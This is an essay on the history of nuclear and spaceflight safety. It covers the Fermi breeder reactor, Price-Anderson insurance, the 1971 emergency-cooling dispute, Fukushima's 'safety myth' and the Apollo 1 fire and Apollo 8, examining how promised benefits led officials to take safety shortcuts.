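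The Enrico Fermi reactor started up in 1963. On 5 October 1966 a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of sodium coolant, and fuel in two assemblies partly melted. Operators shut the reactor down, and no abnormal release of radioactivity reached the surrounding area. The reactor did not run again until 1970 and closed permanently in 1972.

The loose metal came from a liner that the builders had added for safety, so Brooks's warning about trivial details was accurate. The accident did not involve the runaway reaction that had most worried the panel, and the public was not harmed, as the majority had expected. But one good outcome does not show that the risk was acceptable in 1956, when neither the panel nor the Commission could say how large it was.

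### Insurance and the Price-Anderson Act

Utilities also worried about who would pay for a serious accident. Insurers pooled their resources to offer about $60 million of coverage per reactor, four times the most they had provided to any other industry. Reactor builders thought this was too little. Francis McCune of General Electric told Congress in 1957 that without government help his company would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois.

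Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that August. The government agreed to pay up to $500 million in damages beyond the private coverage, and the Act limited the total liability of reactor owners and suppliers to the combined amount, $560 million. If an accident caused more damage than that, the victims would have to divide the available money unless Congress voted more.

The $500 million figure had no technical basis. James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, suggested it because it was halfway between zero and a billion dollars, and Anderson, a former insurance executive, wanted to avoid giving the industry a "blank check". The Commission, though it was responsible for promoting nuclear power, had originally proposed unlimited coverage because nobody could reliably estimate the damage and a ceiling might leave victims without full compensation.

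In March 1957, while Congress was considering the bill, researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory completed WASH-740, a study of major reactor accidents. They assumed a reactor of 100 to 200 megawatts about 30 miles from a large city. In their worst case, half of its radioactive fission products escaped into the air. They estimated up to 3,400 deaths, up to 43,000 injuries and between $500,000 and $7 billion in property damage, depending largely on the weather. At the upper estimate, the Act's $560 million would have covered 8 percent of the property damage, even if none of it went to compensation for deaths and injuries.

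The researchers thought such an accident extremely unlikely but could not calculate how unlikely. Some experts refused to guess. Others put the chance of a major release beyond the containment building between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor each year, but the researchers warned that these numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact". Using the highest estimate, and assuming 100 operating reactors and 3,000 deaths per accident, they calculated that an American's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident would be about one in 50 million, compared with one in 5,000 for car accidents.

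The calculation averages out to three deaths a year across the whole country. That figure does not show how much greater the danger would be for people living near a reactor, or that the deaths would come in rare disasters. Mazuzan and Walker's account of the insurance negotiations also suggests that insurers did not base their prices on the experts' guesses. The provisional liability premium for Dresden was $250,000 a year. At the experts' most pessimistic odds, the expected payout for major releases on a $60 million policy would have been only $600. Insurers also had to allow for smaller accidents and expenses, and they planned to return much of the premium after ten years if losses stayed low. Even so, the gap between the premium and the expected payout reflects how little they knew about the risk.

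Representative Chet Holifield of California, the Joint Committee's only dissenter, saw the limits on private coverage as a warning. He argued that government indemnity would encourage companies to take undue risks, and he wanted reactors kept at isolated sites until engineers had more experience. Holifield favored nuclear power and had cosponsored the bill for government reactors that Murray supported.

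The Act probably improved the position of most accident victims, who might otherwise have had to rely on the private insurance and the assets of a bankrupt utility. But it transferred much of the cost of a major accident from companies to taxpayers, and left victims to bear any damage above the ceiling unless Congress intervened. It also helped companies build reactors that they had said they would not build or operate at their own risk. Walker and Wellock judge that its purpose was largely promotional.

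Anderson used the bill to respond to the secrecy of the breeder case. His amendments made the safety panel permanent by law, required it to review every power reactor application and publish its reports, and required a public hearing on each one. The Commission disliked these changes but accepted them to obtain the indemnity. The House rejected Holifield's proposal to bar the Commission from licensing a reactor after an unfavorable report from the panel. Anderson thought greater openness would build public confidence and help the industry grow faster, so the promise of nuclear power also gave its supporters a reason to demand stricter procedures.

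### Rivalry, caution and open admissions

The United States did not urgently need nuclear electricity in the early 1950s. Walker and Wellock attribute the 1954 Act mostly to officials' desire to preserve American leadership and demonstrate a peaceful use for the atom. Officials found Britain's progress disturbing and feared even more that the Soviet Union would move ahead. Murray warned that countries short of electricity might align themselves with the Soviet Union if it won the nuclear power race.

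This fear was strong in the weeks before the breeder vote. Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee, who sponsored the government reactor bill with Holifield, called the contest "a race in which anything other than victory is a disastrous defeat". The House narrowly rejected the bill in late July 1956, about a week before the commissioners approved the permit. The threat of similar legislation gave Strauss a strong reason to show that private industry was making progress. Rivalry and political pressure could explain much of the haste, although the race seemed worth winning partly because people expected so much of nuclear power.

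The prospect of quick profits explains less of the early licensing. Most utilities were interested in nuclear power but reluctant to move quickly, and a 1957 management symposium concluded that the nuclear industry was unlikely to offer quick profits for a decade. The government had to waive fuel charges and pay for research to attract utilities.

Officials also spoke openly about the danger. Price told Congress in 1956 that the Commission did not expect a catastrophic accident but could not "guarantee against it". McCullough said that keeping the good safety record would require careful design, operation and maintenance, and "a good deal of luck". The Commission set the radiation limit for the public at one-tenth of the limit for workers. Many supporters of nuclear power believed that a serious accident could set the industry back for years.

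Despite their hopes, these officials seem to have acknowledged that reactors were dangerous and decided that some of the evidence could wait. Hope may still have affected how easily they expected engineers to supply the missing evidence, since by Price's account this was the point on which the staff and the panel disagreed.

### Faster licensing since 2024

Congress separated promotion from safety regulation when it created the NRC, but the government has recently pressed the agency to help the industry expand. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 and an executive order President Trump issued on 23 May 2025 aim to speed up licensing. According to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, the order directs the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. Patel (2026) reports in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* that the agency has since proposed a 553-page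 revision of its licensing rules.

In October 2026 the NRC finalized a schedule for disputes over license applications. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that the agency aims to complete most hearings in about a year. Hearings will begin before the staff finish their technical review, so opponents may have to argue their case without the staff's final findings. The licensing standards remain the same.

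Another October rule lets companies support their applications with test data from demonstration reactors run by the Departments of Energy and War. This could provide the kind of evidence Brooks wanted from a prototype. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must still meet NRC requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The NRC describes the rule as a way to directly use the departments' earlier authorizations, so its effect on safety will depend partly on how strict those authorizations were.

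In November the agency also narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that had objected to the Lagoona Beach permit. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee will concentrate on new designs and significant safety issues, partly to help the NRC meet the executive order's deadlines. The committee's chairman supports the change. A reactor as unfamiliar as the 1956 breeder would presumably still be reviewed, but more routine applications may not be. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), from an investor newsletter, reports that the rule would end mandatory committee review for 85 license renewals. The public can comment until 17 December 2026.

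## Keeping bad safety news from damaging nuclear power's promise

The 1956 breeder permit left safety questions open at only one reactor. By 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission had approved dozens of much larger plants that depended on emergency cooling systems nobody had tested under realistic accident conditions, so one bad test could cast doubt on all of them. When a test did go badly, officials tried to keep the result from Congress and the public. In Japan, power companies put off safety upgrades partly because upgrading would suggest that their existing plants were unsafe.

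### The reactor boom

In 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $66 million. The company expected to lose money but hoped to convince utilities that nuclear power could compete with coal. Westinghouse, its main rival, made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them. Walker and Wellock report that utilities bought 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967, when reactors made up almost half of the generating capacity they ordered.

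Oyster Creek was a 515-megawatt plant. By the late 1960s manufacturers were selling reactors of more than 1,000 megawatts, although the industry's operating experience came from plants of about 200 megawatts or less. The manufacturers argued that larger plants would produce cheaper electricity, and used calculations to scale up the smaller designs. Utilities had scaled up coal plants in the same way since the early 1950s, and by this time the biggest ones were disappointing their owners. A reactor failure could also endanger nearby towns, which a breakdown at a coal plant usually would not.

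The Commission's regulatory staff grew by about 50% between 1965 and 1970, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, so each employee had on average more than four times as many cases. Getting a construction permit took about a year in 1965 and more than 18 months by 1970, and one utility executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition. The staff also knew that the commissioners wanted the industry to grow. In his history *Containing the Atom* (not Jasanoff and Kim's article of the same title), J. Samuel Walker finds that the commissioners did not interfere directly in licensing but inevitably influenced how the staff thought.

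The commissioners still believed in much the same promise as their predecessors. Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who chaired the Commission from 1961 to 1971, wrote with William Corliss in 1971 that nuclear power would soon be "so cheap and so abundant" that it would greatly speed the development of poor countries. Seaborg also promoted it as the answer to air pollution and said it looked "like Mr. Clean" beside coal.

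### Why emergency cooling mattered

Operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction quickly, but radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel. If a large pipe breaks, the cooling water rushes out and the fuel grows hotter. An emergency core cooling system must then pump or spray in enough water to keep the fuel from melting. It has little time, because the fuel sits inside thin tubes of zirconium, a metal that reacts with steam at high temperatures. The reaction produces hydrogen and more heat and can make the tubes brittle. If they shatter and the core collapses, water can no longer circulate through it.

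Until the mid-1960s, the Commission expected the containment building to hold the radioactive material even if the fuel melted. Larger reactors undermined that assumption because they produced more decay heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged the buildings in proportion. Molten fuel might burn through the steel reactor vessel and then through the concrete floor. Engineers called this the "China syndrome" because the fuel would be heading in the direction of China. Protecting the public from a large release now depended heavily on emergency cooling, and some older plants had almost none.

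The Commission appointed a task force in October 1966 at the urging of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory led it, and six of the other eleven members came from industry. Ergen warned that their report might be too optimistic. He and a minority of members thought many of its conclusions were "judgments rather than solid fact" and considered dissenting until their colleagues agreed to revisions. The task force reported a year later that existing cooling systems were reliable enough to prevent a meltdown. But it was also the first official body to acknowledge publicly that it could not be certain the containment building would hold if the cooling failed.

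The Commission published the report after requesting changes so that it would not alarm readers. The staff had drafted several press releases, including a long summary, and the commissioners chose the least informative. They also withdrew the report's number in the Commission's regular series, which made copies harder to obtain. They had withheld an earlier update of the WASH-740 accident study entirely.

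### Research money for the breeder

The Commission hoped to settle the cooling question with the Loss-of-Fluid Test, or LOFT, at its testing station in Idaho. Engineers would build a small reactor, break one of its pipes and see whether the emergency water cooled the fuel. In 1967 they planned to start the nuclear tests in 1971, but by early 1970 they expected to start in late 1974.

Money was part of the problem, because the Johnson administration wanted savings to offset the cost of the Vietnam War and its social programs. The Bureau of the Budget asked why spending on reactor safety should keep growing when the Commission was licensing "substantial numbers" of reactors it had judged to be safe. The Commission answered that it had issued only construction permits and still had many safety issues to resolve before most of the plants could operate. Conditional approval made this misunderstanding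 likely, since each permit gave outsiders the impression that the safety questions were settled.

Milton Shaw, who directed reactor development, had to divide the limited budget between the water-cooled reactors that utilities were buying and the fast breeder. The commissioners and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy were impatient for a commercial breeder. Seaborg called it "a priority national goal" that would assure an essentially unlimited supply of energy. Spending on safety research for water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. Breeder safety received $5.2 million in fiscal 1969 and $7 million in fiscal 1970.

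Shaw moved money from safety research on the reactors that utilities were already building to safety research on the breeder, which was years from commercial use. It would be unfair to say that he neglected safety, but the Advisory Committee and the regulatory staff both wanted more research on the utilities' reactors, so the cuts meet the definition of a safety shortcut. The commissioners supported Shaw's choice and openly said they wanted the breeder because it promised unlimited energy, so the link between that promise and the safety budget is fairly well documented.

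It is less clear how much the cuts delayed LOFT. Walker thinks tight budgets may not have been the main cause. The contractor, Phillips Petroleum, managed the project poorly. The Commission had also changed the purpose of the tests in 1967, which forced a redesign, and Shaw insisted on strict quality standards for the test reactor. Manufacturers thought much of the research was unnecessary, and members of the Advisory Committee disagreed about how much they could learn about large reactors from a small one. The cuts more clearly affected other experiments, and researchers had to suspend or abandon some of them.

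### The cooling tests of 1970

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small tests in preparation for LOFT. They electrically heated a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, let the cooling water escape, and then injected emergency water. High steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break as the original coolant. The researchers reported in February 1971 that the emergency water had provided "little or no cooling".

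A real system might still have worked despite this result. The model had a single loop of piping, while a commercial reactor had two to four, so water that missed the core in the model might have reached it by another route in a real plant. It was more troubling that nobody had expected the result, because this cast doubt on the methods the Commission used to predict how emergency cooling would perform. One of the scientists felt "pretty sure we can flood the core" but could not say how large the margin of safety was.

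Researchers at Oak Ridge had meanwhile found that the zirconium tubes became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or after 35 minutes at 1,950°F, although manufacturers claimed that the tubes would hold as long as the core stayed below 2,700°F. The tubes could also swell by more than 100% and block the flow of water, whereas industry tests had suggested a limit of 60%.

Harold Price, by then the Commission's director of regulation, told the Advisory Committee in March that his staff doubted whether it could testify "with reasonable assurance" that emergency cooling was adequate at several plants under review. Price asked a task force under the nuclear engineer Stephen Hanauer to investigate, and wanted no public discussion until it had reported. Hanauer was soon asking, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?" He had learned that eight of the twelve researchers supporting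 LOFT in Idaho would lose their jobs unless more money arrived. Technicians had also taken the test apparatus apart to build a better one and could not afford to put it back together.

The law required the Commission to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed" of all its activities. Officials still withheld the test results until two committee members heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. Seaborg then hastily wrote to the committee's chairman, Senator John Pastore. The Washington Post put the story on its front page on 26 May 1971.

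The result had alarmed Price's staff, so these officials were not drifting into the "normalization of deviance" that Diane Vaughan later described, in which people gradually accept a known fault. But some regions were short of electricity, the Joint Committee was complaining about slow licensing, and opponents of new plants were already raising emergency cooling at hearings. Seaborg was also seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder. At a cabinet meeting on 13 April, while Hanauer's group was still at work, he told Nixon that the chance of a reactor accident was "so small it's difficult to estimate".

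Seaborg may well have believed this. Both he and Shaw thought others were exaggerating the cooling problem. The breeder's strongest supporters were therefore among those least worried by the tests, as we would expect if hope lowered their estimate of the danger. Their confidence could also have come from years of running reactors without serious harm to the public.

### Interim rules and public hearings

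On 19 June 1971, three days before the Joint Committee was to open hearings on licensing, the Commission announced interim rules for emergency cooling. The rules required that, after a pipe break, the zirconium tubes not exceed 2,300°F and no more than 1% of the metal react with water or steam. Because of the Idaho tests, manufacturers also had to assume that any emergency water injected while the original coolant was still rushing out would be lost. The rules were costly for some utilities. Two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida, for example, might have to run at temperatures an estimated 7 or 8% lower and so produce less power.

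Hanauer's task force had not finished its work, and some of its members considered the computer programs unreliable on important safety questions. Walker concludes that the Commission acted so quickly mainly for political reasons and failed to achieve what it wanted. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology in the Vietnam War and the arms race, called for a halt to new operating licenses. Researchers at Oak Ridge privately doubted that the 2,300°F limit would always keep the tubes from becoming brittle. In December a licensing board announced that it lacked enough information to license the Indian Point II reactor in New York.

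The Commission then held 135 days of public hearings over a year and a half, which produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Its own experts disagreed in front of reporters about the value of the interim rules. The final rules differed from the interim ones in small but important ways.

The regulatory staff took the Idaho tests seriously but did not think they revealed a fundamental flaw, because it judged reactor designs on pessimistic assumptions. It assumed, for instance, that the largest pipe would break completely and that every fuel rod would become equally hot. Other experiments, including tests of systems that sprayed water onto the core, had largely matched predictions. Pessimistic assumptions offer less protection against a kind of failure that nobody has thought of, and the steam blockage had come as a surprise. Still, this was a respectable reply to the staff's critics, and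 the staff could have made it openly as soon as the results came in.

Seaborg left in the summer of 1971. The next chairman, James Schlesinger, told industry leaders that October not to expect the Commission to fight their "political, social, and commercial battles". But critics continued to attack the Commission's double role, and in 1974 Congress split it into the NRC and a separate energy research agency. Supporters of nuclear power also had a reason to want the split. After the Arab oil embargo, Nixon had asked for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing reactors and presumably do it faster.

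### Japan's assurance of complete safety

When Price announced the interim rules, he said that nobody could "guarantee absolute safety". Japanese officials came much closer to offering that guarantee. In 1974, as the government turned to nuclear power after the oil crisis, Moriyama Kinji, chairman of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, told parliament that he was "100 percent confident" in the safety of the country's standard reactor type. The government was offering large subsidies to towns that would accept a plant. In a country that remembered Hiroshima and Nagasaki, officials sharply contrasted dangerous weapons with safe civilian reactors. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, the government told parliament that its measures for managing accidents were "perfect". Critics came to call such assurances the "safety myth".

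On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami about 14 to 15 meters high knocked out the power at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The cooling systems failed, and the fuel in three reactors melted. TEPCO had originally designed the plant for a tsunami of about 3.1 meters, the height of the 1960 Chilean tsunami. Downer (2014) points out in *In the Shadow of Tomioka* that geologists had long known of a tsunami that struck the area in 869. The evidence suggested that such tsunamis recurred about once every thousand years.

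TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013), written after critics had dismissed an earlier internal report as self-justification, frankly explains why the company was unprepared. Between 1994 and 2002 the company added some equipment for severe accidents, including vents for its containment vessels, but it made little progress after that. Managers believed that acknowledging a need for more would make it very difficult to explain that the existing plants were safe enough. They feared that an admission would strengthen a lawsuit seeking to revoke a plant's permit, cause public unease and lead to a long shutdown. The electric companies' federation, which included TEPCO, strongly opposed making severe-accident measures compulsory, partly because it feared that new rules would hurt the industry's position in lawsuits, such as one seeking to revoke the government's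 permit for another company's plant.

A promise of complete safety can make a worthwhile upgrade look like a bad decision. Suppose that an upgrade costs C and lowers the chance of an accident by r, and that an accident would cost the company A. The upgrade is worth buying if r × A > C. If the company has told everyone that the plant is already safe, the upgrade may also bring lawsuits, a shutdown or lost trust, at a cost of D. The condition then becomes

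r × A > C + D.

Suppose an accident would cost a company 10,000 and a safety upgrade lowers the chance of one by half a percentage point. The upgrade is then worth 50 to the company, so it is a good investment at a price of 20. But if installing it also means admitting the danger, and that admission costs another 40, the total of 60 exceeds the benefit, even though the plant is exactly as dangerous as before. A company that had always described safety as something it would keep improving would lose much less by admitting the danger.

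Managers who want to protect the program may worry more about admitting a safety problem than about having an accident. An accident might never happen, but an admission could close the plants within weeks. Fear of a program-ending accident may therefore not always make hopeful people careful.

Some of the people who gave this assurance also seem to have come to believe it. In December 1999 a flood at the Blayais plant in France caused a loss of power. TEPCO's engineers studied why the flood walls had failed and decided that Japanese designs already allowed for the worst waves, but they paid little attention to how easily a flood could cut off all power. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American regulators ordered plants to prepare for the loss of large parts of a site. TEPCO's staff visited American plants but did not notice these preparations. In 2011 its workers had to improvise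 very similar measures, pumping in water from fire engines and powering gauges with temporary batteries. TEPCO concluded that it might have prevented the accident if it had prepared adequately.

### Money and regulatory capture

The Japanese parliament's inquiry put more weight on the close relationship between the company and its regulators. NAIIC's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* describes the accident as "a profoundly manmade disaster". In its opening message, the chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, complained that the same bureaucracy had been responsible for promoting and regulating nuclear power, and that resisting regulators and covering up small accidents had become accepted practice. According to BBC's *Fukushima report*, the inquiry blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear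 Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012) quotes the inquiry's finding that regulators and TEPCO's managers had "deliberately postponed" decisions despite several opportunities to act.

This account describes regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Senior officials typically spent two or three years at Japan's nuclear safety agency before returning to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Power companies gave money to politicians, bought advertising, paid for research and created well-paid advisory posts for retired bureaucrats. The rules were also weak. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which replaced the old agency in 2012, they did not cover severe accidents, and regulators had no legal means of applying new requirements to existing plants.

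TEPCO's own explanation supports much of this. Its managers considered further safety measures too expensive and spent much of their budget on keeping the plants running for as much of the year as possible. They feared shutdowns largely because of the expense, so a good part of D in the calculation above is money. A company with no vision of the future might have behaved in much the same way.

But some decisions are harder to explain by money alone. Downer cites evidence that the safety agency declined to adopt new international standards for fear of undermining public trust in nuclear power. Politicians from both the ruling and opposition parties had also embraced civilian nuclear power in 1954, when Japan had no nuclear industry to reward them. Their early enthusiasm does not explain why TEPCO's managers made particular decisions fifty years later. Most plausibly, regulatory capture left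 nobody to force the upgrades through, and the assurance of safety gave managers another reason not to propose them.

Kurokawa also blamed Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience" and a reluctance to question authority. Downer is skeptical, because investigators have found similar failings in every country that has both nuclear power and a free press. Soviet experts said an accident like the one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania could not happen in their country, and Western experts later blamed Chernobyl on Soviet practices. The American cooling dispute is another reason to doubt the cultural explanation, since officials in Washington also hid bad news.

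### Lost trust and stricter rules

The American program had its own meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced it to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radioactivity escaped, which supports the staff's earlier claim that its designs were conservative. But regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, and this reactor was destroyed by a small mechanical failure made worse by human error.

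Many people already distrusted the nuclear authorities by then. In one survey after the accident, opponents of new plants outnumbered supporters for the first time. The NRC imposed new rules that paid particular attention to operators' mistakes. In *NRC historian details 'safe enough' reactor debate*, Behr (2021) reports historian Thomas Wellock's finding that utilities canceled at least 120 proposed plants because of public anxiety, regulatory pressure and rising construction costs. We can't tell how many of these cancellations resulted from secrecy, and some of the plants would probably have been too expensive anyway. Wellock told Behr that numbers do not persuade the public about safety and that "it's much more about trust."

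The consequences were worse in Japan. Officials had assumed that any radioactive leak would stay within the grounds of a plant, so no outside body had to approve plans for evacuating the surrounding area. More than 700 Fukushima residents died from exhaustion or a lack of medical care during and after the disorganized evacuation. All of the country's reactors shut down for a time. Nuclear power supplied about a third of Japan's electricity before the accident and 9% in 2025. Companies that had resisted severe-accident rules now have to meet them before restarting a reactor.

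Nuclear power's reputation recovered more quickly in other countries. Germany decided to close its reactors, but Downer reports that the number of reactors planned, proposed or under construction worldwide rose from 547 before the Fukushima accident to 558 a year later. In Downer's view, the industry remained credible partly because experts could present the accident as exceptional or as the fault of one company, one country or one old design.

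## The Moon race and its deadlines

President Kennedy set a deadline for the Moon landing, whereas supporters of nuclear power seldom promised abundant electricity by a particular year. Everyone could therefore count the months that a safety delay would use up. The deadline put pressure on the people who built and flew the Apollo spacecraft, but Kennedy's promise also brought them money for tests and meant that the public would see any disaster.

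### A promise with a date

The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space on 12 April 1961. Six weeks later Kennedy (1961), in *Excerpt from the ‘Special Message to the Congress on Urgent National Needs’*, asked Americans to commit themselves to "landing a man on the moon and returning him safely to the Earth" before the decade was out. He also asked for weather and communications satellites, and for a nuclear rocket that might one day carry explorers to the edge of the solar system. But in a private meeting that he recorded in November 1962, he told NASA's head, James Webb, "I'm not that interested in space"; he wanted to beat the Soviet Union.

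Kennedy had promised a safe return as well as a date, so losing a crew would also break the promise. He told Congress that the country was taking "an additional risk by making it in full view of the world". Congress funded NASA generously, and by 1966 the agency was spending more than 4% of the federal budget. About 400,000 people worked on Apollo. According to NASA, the only comparable efforts were the Panama Canal in peacetime and the Manhattan Project in wartime.

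In the earlier model of when to wait, d was the share of the benefit that a delay destroys. Without a deadline, d grows gradually, but a deadline keeps it near zero while the schedule has months to spare, then makes it jump when one more test would push the landing past the date. Suppose that a landing after 1969 would be worth half as much, and that a test would cut the chance of disaster from 10% to 5%. The test is always worth doing while there is time to spare, but after that it is worth doing only if the harm from a disaster would be more than 8.5 times the full benefit of landing on time. A dated promise should therefore make managers careful early in a program and hurried near the end. Apollo did not follow this pattern exactly, because managers also had to meet a launch date for each earlier flight.

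### The fire on the launch pad

Astronauts on NASA's earlier Mercury and Gemini flights breathed pure oxygen at about a third of normal air pressure. Pure oxygen needed lighter and simpler equipment than a gas mixture, and it reduced the risk of "the bends", the illness divers get when pressure falls quickly. During ground tests, however, technicians filled the cabin with oxygen at slightly above the outside pressure, so the crew sat in about five times as much oxygen as ordinary air contains.

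Emmanuel Roth, a medical researcher, surveyed cabin atmospheres for NASA. According to *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, a NASA history, he warned in 1964 that natural fabrics, most synthetics and some supposedly flame-proof materials would burn violently in pure oxygen, and advised keeping them out of the spacecraft. In 1966 Hilliard Paige of General Electric wrote to Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo spacecraft program, that the first fire in a spacecraft might well be fatal. Shea answered that his engineers thought they had enough margin to keep a fire from starting, but "if one ever does, we do have problems".

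According to its report, the Senate committee that later investigated heard only one explanation for this confidence. Officials believed they had removed every source of ignition, so a fire could not start. Sixteen crewed Mercury and Gemini flights without a cabin fire had seemed to confirm this.

On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in a sealed command module, the cabin they were to fly in. The rocket beneath them held no fuel. A fire broke out at 6:31 in the evening, and the rising pressure held the inward-opening hatch shut. All three men died. Workers needed about five minutes to open the hatches, and the first firemen arrived eight or nine minutes after the alarm. According to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, NASA had not classed the test as hazardous, so the launch center had not taken the usual emergency precautions.

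Grissom had said publicly that the conquest of space was worth the risk of life. Like many of his colleagues, he expected serious accidents, but most of them expected those accidents to happen in space. The crew's acceptance of the dangers of flight in general does not show that they knew about the danger of this test.

Leaving so much flammable material in the cabin counts as a safety shortcut, because a researcher NASA had hired to study the question had advised against it. Failing to see that the rehearsal itself was dangerous was more of an honest mistake.

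The Apollo 204 Review Board (1967), whose members included the astronaut Frank Borman, investigated the fire in less than ten weeks with the support of about 1,500 people. It never identified the exact source of ignition, but it found poor design, workmanship and quality control, along with combustible material close to possible ignition sources. The contractor, North American Aviation, had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes still to make. In December 1965, more than a year before the fire, the Apollo program director, General Samuel Phillips, had warned the company's president that he was "definitely not satisfied with the progress and outlook" in a letter that NASA has published.

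The unfinished changes suggest haste. The crew's flight was due to launch on 21 February, less than four weeks after the rehearsal. But nobody has produced a memo in which an official refused to remove the flammable material because of the 1969 landing deadline. Engineers had technical reasons for choosing oxygen, and its good record on earlier flights would have reassured managers even without a deadline. The deadline probably made it harder to stop and reconsider, without being the original cause of the danger.

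Its effect on the response is clearer. The board's early advice in February, quoted in Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, was to replace combustible materials where possible, arrange the rest so that a fire could not spread, and burn a full-scale mockup to test the result. Engineers designed a hatch that opened outward within seconds. They also had to choose a new cabin atmosphere. Adding a second gas could bring back the risk of the bends, according to the Senate report republished by NASA. After the flammability tests, NASA chose a mixture of 60% oxygen and 40% nitrogen for the launch pad, with a change to low-pressure oxygen during the flight.

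No American crew flew for more than 20 months after the fire. NASA had time for the pause because almost three years of the decade remained, and it could also afford the staff it needed. *Race with the Decade* describes how Eberhard Rees, a manufacturing expert on loan from another NASA center, pressed North American to send engineers to its suppliers' plants and to borrow inspectors from General Electric. A program with less money, or one that had the same fire in 1969, might have settled for a much less thorough response.

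### Sending Apollo 8 around the Moon

NASA's Moon rocket, the Saturn V, performed well in its first test flight, which carried no crew, in November 1967. Managers had decided in 1963 to fly all three stages on the first launch instead of testing them one by one, mainly to save time. On the second test, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently along its length, two second-stage engines shut down early, and the third-stage engine failed to restart.

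By August the lunar module, which would carry two astronauts to the Moon's surface, was months late. George Low, who had replaced Shea, proposed using the next Saturn V to send a crew around the Moon in December without the module. Waiting for it would have endangered the 1969 landing. Intelligence reports also suggested that the Soviet Union might soon send cosmonauts around the Moon.

The idea of a lunar flight shocked Webb at first. He and the head of human spaceflight, George Mueller, approved only preparations, and NASA delayed the final decision until Apollo 7 had tested the redesigned spacecraft for 11 days in Earth orbit that October. Meanwhile, engineers reproduced the rocket's faults on the ground and tested repairs. NASA announced the lunar flight on 12 November.

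The estimates of the danger were frightening, though none was a real calculation. When Borman's wife, Susan, asked the flight director Chris Kraft for her husband's chances of coming home, he said "fifty-fifty". William Anders, another crew member, later said he had expected equal chances of success, returning without reaching the Moon, and dying. Jerome Lederer, NASA's safety director for human spaceflight, said publicly just before launch that the mission involved "risks of great magnitude", probably including some nobody had foreseen. The spacecraft and rocket had 5.6 million parts, he said, so even at 99.9% reliability NASA could expect 5,600 defects.

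Apollo 8 succeeded, but it flew without a lunar module and so lacked an important backup. In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, and its crew survived by using the lunar module as a lifeboat. The same explosion on Apollo 8's outward journey would almost certainly have killed Borman, Anders and Jim Lovell.

Even so, Apollo 8 looks more like a considered risk than a safety shortcut. The engineers whose systems were involved reviewed the plan and supported it, the crew knew the risks, and a bad result from Apollo 7 could have stopped it. The mission also gave flight controllers practice in lunar navigation and communications before anyone tried to land. There is also a safety argument for skipping a flight, since every launch exposes a crew to danger. The deadline made managers willing to take a larger step than they had planned, but they checked carefully that they could.

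NASA's *What Made Apollo A Success?* (1970), a set of articles by the program's managers and engineers, attributes Apollo's success to reliable hardware, thorough mission planning and well-trained crews. This account may be biased, since people who have just succeeded tend to approve of their own methods.

### The calculation that supposedly alarmed NASA

A popular story holds that NASA calculated Apollo's chances of success early on, then stopped because it disliked the result. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* repeats the best-known version, in which a NASA analysis put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent" and the agency's administrator ended such work because "the numbers could do irreparable harm". If true, the administrator's decision would closely resemble the Atomic Energy Commission's handling of its failed cooling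 tests.

Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, doesn't date the calculation or name the administrator. The wording probably comes from *The Space Shuttle* (Bell and Esch, 1989), a magazine article published twenty years after the first Moon landing. NASA's 2002 guide to risk assessment introduces the episode with "Legend has it".

A document from the time gives quite different numbers. NASA's *Apollo Reliability and Quality Assurance Program Quarterly Status Report* (1965) lists goals for the landing mission of 0.90 for mission success and 0.999 for crew safety. NASA had also set a reliability target for each rocket stage and each part of the spacecraft. Because the mission needed all of them to work, its chance of success was the product of the targets:

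0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.98 ≈ 0.80.

Even if every contractor had met the reliability target in its contract at the time, the calculated probability of mission success would have been 0.73, short of the 0.90 goal. The calculated probability of crew safety was 0.96, which meant a one-in-25 chance of losing the crew, 40 times the chance that the safety goal allowed.

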